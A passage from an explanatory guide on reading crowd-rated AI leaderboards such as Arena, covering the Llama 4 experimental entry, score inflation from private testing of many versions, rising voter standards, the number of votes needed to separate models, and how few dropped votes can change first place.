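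The method is also expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on recruiting and training judges for 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 a vote. Among other things, the guidelines told judges to put a character's long-term interests ahead of an easy compromise. A high rating therefore means that a model met Wang and colleagues' standard of social intelligence, which ordinary users might not share.

### What a rating certifies

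A crowd rating supports a claim that one model's answers are better than another's, judged by what the voters prefer. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead in November 2026 meant that Arena's voters, asking their own questions, would choose its answers over Gemini 4 Argon's about 51% of the time if the answers matched in style. That figure doesn't account for how precise the ratings are, who the voters were or which versions the companies had tested privately. The rating doesn't establish that either model's answers were correct, since people can prefer a fluent mistake, or even that they were good.

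The claim covers the kinds of questions people brought. About a third of the votes concerned software and information technology, and on those questions alone Arena put Gemini 4 Carbon just one point ahead of the next model. The mix of questions can also change while the models stay the same. Since May 2026, Arena has counted battles it created from ordinary chats, which contain longer and harder questions and more programming than the rest. Someone choosing a model for legal letters should look for a category close to that work. If there isn't one, they should expect little help from the overall ranking.

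A rating also depends on whose preferences it records. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the raw rankings of the 49 models that appeared on both Compar:IA, which has French users, and Arena, which has an international public. The two groups largely agreed, but not closely enough for one ranking to replace the other.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The raw ranking better predicts what people will prefer if they are like the voters and will read the answers as the model writes them. The adjusted ranking is more relevant if a company's software will strip out the formatting or its instructions will fix the length. When the rankings disagree as much as they did about GPT-5.3, a buyer should run a small blind comparison on their own questions, with the answers in the format they plan to use.

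## Read a crowd-rated leaderboard: models, voters and number of votes

A model can rise or fall on a leaderboard without becoming better or worse. Its maker may have entered the best-scoring of many versions, the voters may have raised their standards, or there may be too few votes to distinguish it from the models ranked near it.

### The Llama 4 entry of April 2025

In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on LMArena (now Arena), which put it in second place. The downloadable version was a different model. It ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

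LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

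Style control would not have exposed the problem, because it moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. Voters may have liked things that the adjustment did not account for, such as the emoticons, or the two versions may have differed in substance too. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page of benchmark results, ranked the released model 15th of the 101 models then on its list. That is also well below second place, though the two lists cover different models.

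### The best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta did a lot of private testing before its entry. The researchers came from several universities, a research institute and Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They examined two million battles and 243 models, and found 27 anonymous models from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. A company could see how each version scored and publish only the best result.

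This inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters several identical copies of a model, and each gets 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. By chance, each copy's share of wins will differ a little from 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points. The highest of *k* such ratings will exceed the true one by an average of

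*m*<sub>*k*</sub> × standard error,

where *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average maximum of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

| Identical copies tested | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
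| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

With 27 copies and 1,000 votes per copy, the published rating would be 22 points too high on average. That is about two thirds of the gap between first and 15th place on Arena in November 2026.

New votes reduce the inflation because they played no part in choosing the winning copy. If the site adds 2,000 new votes to the copy's original 1,000, about a third of the 22 points remains, and none remains if the site discards the original votes.

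Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. But a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

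#### How much a company can gain

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures come from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 in the table, which ignores ties and so slightly overstates the noise.

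A gain of 50 or 100 points is possible only if voters really like some versions much more than others. Arena argues that any large gain must then come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is a fair answer if you want to know which model Arena's voters prefer, but less reassuring if you treat the rating as a measure of general ability. A company with 27 equally able versions can choose the one whose manner voters like most, and that version will keep its advantage when new votes come in.

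Even on a leaderboard without private testing, the top score tends to be too high, because the leader usually owes its place to luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks. In seven, the correction to the top score was more than one percentage point, and in 12, the leading tier contained several models that the data could not separate.

### Unequal numbers of battles

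Some companies' models also appeared in far more battles than other companies' models. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together had received about 40% of the site's data, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received about 30% between them.

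Extra battles make a rating more precise without directly raising it, and they can give the company more of the voters' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues trained one model without any Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions typical of the site, the first model's win rate was 23.5% and the second's was 49.9%. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not people, had scored ArenaHard. The experiment is good evidence that training on the site's questions helps a model answer similar ones, but it did not measure how many rating points a company would gain.

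Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's record stays as it was. If visitors later ask harder questions, the rating formula will combine old results on easy questions with new results on hard ones as if the questions had not changed.

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

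### The rules in 2026

Arena's rules still allow the main practice in dispute. The rules dated 30 April 2026 let companies test several versions of a model anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw any version. A later version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms.

Other rules address some of the earlier problems. Arena marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, and removes the mark once it has enough fresh votes. A company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

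These rules would have caught the Llama 4 entry if Meta had sought an early listing for it, but they do not reveal how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every version's score and to set a public limit, such as three versions at a time. The rules require neither.

### Voters who become harder to please

People often complain that a chatbot has become worse. Sometimes its maker has changed it, but the people judging it may also have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated the two explanations in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only comparisons between "frozen" models, which were either dated versions that the makers had promised not to change or models with fixed downloadable weights.

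Voters on the site could choose an answer, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The models on the site improved enough that a typical one from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles went from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end, so voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved.

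Chen and colleagues checked whether new voters or harder questions could explain the change:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same frozen pair | 1.71 points |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by date of arrival | 1.25 points |
| Easy questions in English, one exchange only | 1.30 points |

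So individual voters became harsher, and newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers. The evidence on individuals is slightly weaker than it looks because the site identified voters by network address, which several people may share. The records also contain no text, so the researchers could control for a question's type and difficulty but could not compare votes on identical questions.

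Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make a voter harsher in the next. This is consistent with voters' standards shifting slowly with experience. The data cannot show whether voters wanted better answers or had learned to notice more faults.

#### Why choices between two answers hold up better

Chen and colleagues describe a voter who has a quality threshold *r* and sees two answers of quality *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>. The voter answers "both are bad" if both fall below *r*, and otherwise picks the better one. For example, a voter who rates the answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and has a threshold of 4 picks the first. After a year of using better chatbots, the same voter's threshold may have risen to 7. The voter would then choose "both are bad", even though the first answer still seems better.

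Voters need a remembered standard to decide whether either answer is good enough, but not to choose between the two, because both are on the screen. This explanation fits the votes from January to August 2024, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those for one answer or the other) showed no trend while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by up to 9.4 points and then partly recovered, but there were few votes in those months.

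A rating can still move when voters' preferences between two models stay the same, depending on how the leaderboard counts "both are bad" votes. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, 19% of votes are ordinary ties, and the site counts ties and "both are bad" votes alike as half a win for each side. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger model's score falls from 60.9% to 59.6%, and its lead shrinks from about 77 rating points to 68.

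#### Keep some models fixed

The remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the battles as a reference. Suppose "both are bad" votes on a company's chatbot rise by nine points in half a year. If they also rose by eight points for pairs of unchanged models, the company has only one point left to explain.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that a fixed set of questions and answers would be a stricter reference, since frozen models still face new questions. They also recommend asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable.

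The data end in August 2024, so we do not know whether standards have kept rising at the same rate. But any rating on a fixed scale, including the share of "both are bad" votes, should include a date, because it is unsafe to compare such figures across years without a reference.

### How many votes it takes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for planning a comparison of two models. If voters prefer one model with probability 0.5 + *δ*, the number of decisive votes needed is

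*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)<sup>2</sup> × 0.25 / *δ*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.63 / *δ*<sup>2</sup>.

A test at the 5% level needs about 2.63/*δ*² votes to have a 90% chance of detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by *δ*. For a 52% win rate, *δ* is 0.02, so the test needs 2.63/0.0004, or about 6,600 votes. Halving the difference quadruples the number of votes needed.

| True win rate | Rating gap | Decisive votes needed |
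|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 points | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 points | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 points | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 points | 263 |

These counts are for direct contests. In Chen's data, about 36% of all votes were ties or "both are bad", so 6,600 decisive votes would take about 10,200 battles. A leaderboard mostly compares models indirectly, which takes more votes. If each model faces equally strong opponents whose ratings we already know exactly, each needs about 13,000 decisive votes to separate 52% from 50%.

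Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead in November 2026 corresponds to the first row, so each of the top two models would need about 53,000 decisive votes. Arena's 9.2 million votes average about 43,000 per model, including ties. Arena can list a new model after 1,000 votes.

Lee also looked at 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. In six of them (17.6%), the win rate was within ten points of an even split. The typical pair in that group needed about 500 votes, more than most such pairs receive. The percentage is imprecise because the sample is small, but the formula does not depend on it.

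Lee suggests estimating *δ* with a small pilot. If one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, the formula gives a required sample of about 730 votes. But a pilot that small gives an unreliable estimate, because the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. It is safer to calculate the number of votes from the smallest difference that would matter, as in an equivalence test.

He also argues that a fixed set of well-chosen questions needs fewer votes than open voting, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 such questions, as his example. Results varied less from question to question on MT-Bench, but his figures show no larger gaps between models. The median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena.

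### Two votes that changed first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. The method estimates how much each vote affects the rating gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings.

| Votes or results | Removed to change first place | Share of the total |
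|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved this version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. The rating formula gives such upsets a lot of weight. A loss to an equal opponent puts a model half a win below its expected score, while a loss to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time puts it 0.95 of a win below.

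The finding is less alarming than it sounds because the method searches for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would hardly ever matter. Basketball ratings were more fragile than those of Vision Arena or Search Arena, even though nobody doubts who won the games. The Chatbot Arena result does show that the top two models were nearly tied, so it was a mistake to treat one as the winner.

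Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions made MT-Bench more robust. But MT-Bench also had only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the leader is well ahead, so the comparison does not show that experts were the reason. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are and removing questions that don't help distinguish models.

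Small margins also make cheating easier. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and others in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks.

### Questions to ask before citing a rank

In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all eight computer scientists who gave interviews distrusted leaderboard ranks, yet all still used them as a rough guide. That is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist. Anyone who wants to cite a rank as evidence should first ask:

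1. **Is this the model people can use?** Check the full name and version. Words such as "experimental" or "preview" are a reason to look for a separate entry for the released model.
2. **Did the votes come in after its release?** If the score is still preliminary, wait or say so.
3. **How many versions did the company test?** Few companies will say. Without an answer, a lead of 10 or 20 points on a few thousand votes may be luck.
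4. **What win rate does the lead imply?** "Preferred in 51% of votes" gives readers a better idea of a seven-point lead than "ranked first".
5. **Do both models have enough votes to support that difference?** If their intervals overlap substantially, report a group of leading models instead of a winner.
6. **Would a few upsets change the order?** Where the votes are public, rerun the ratings without the most influential ones.
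7. **When did people vote?** Give the date, and do not compare approval rates from different years unless the same frozen models were in both sets of battles.
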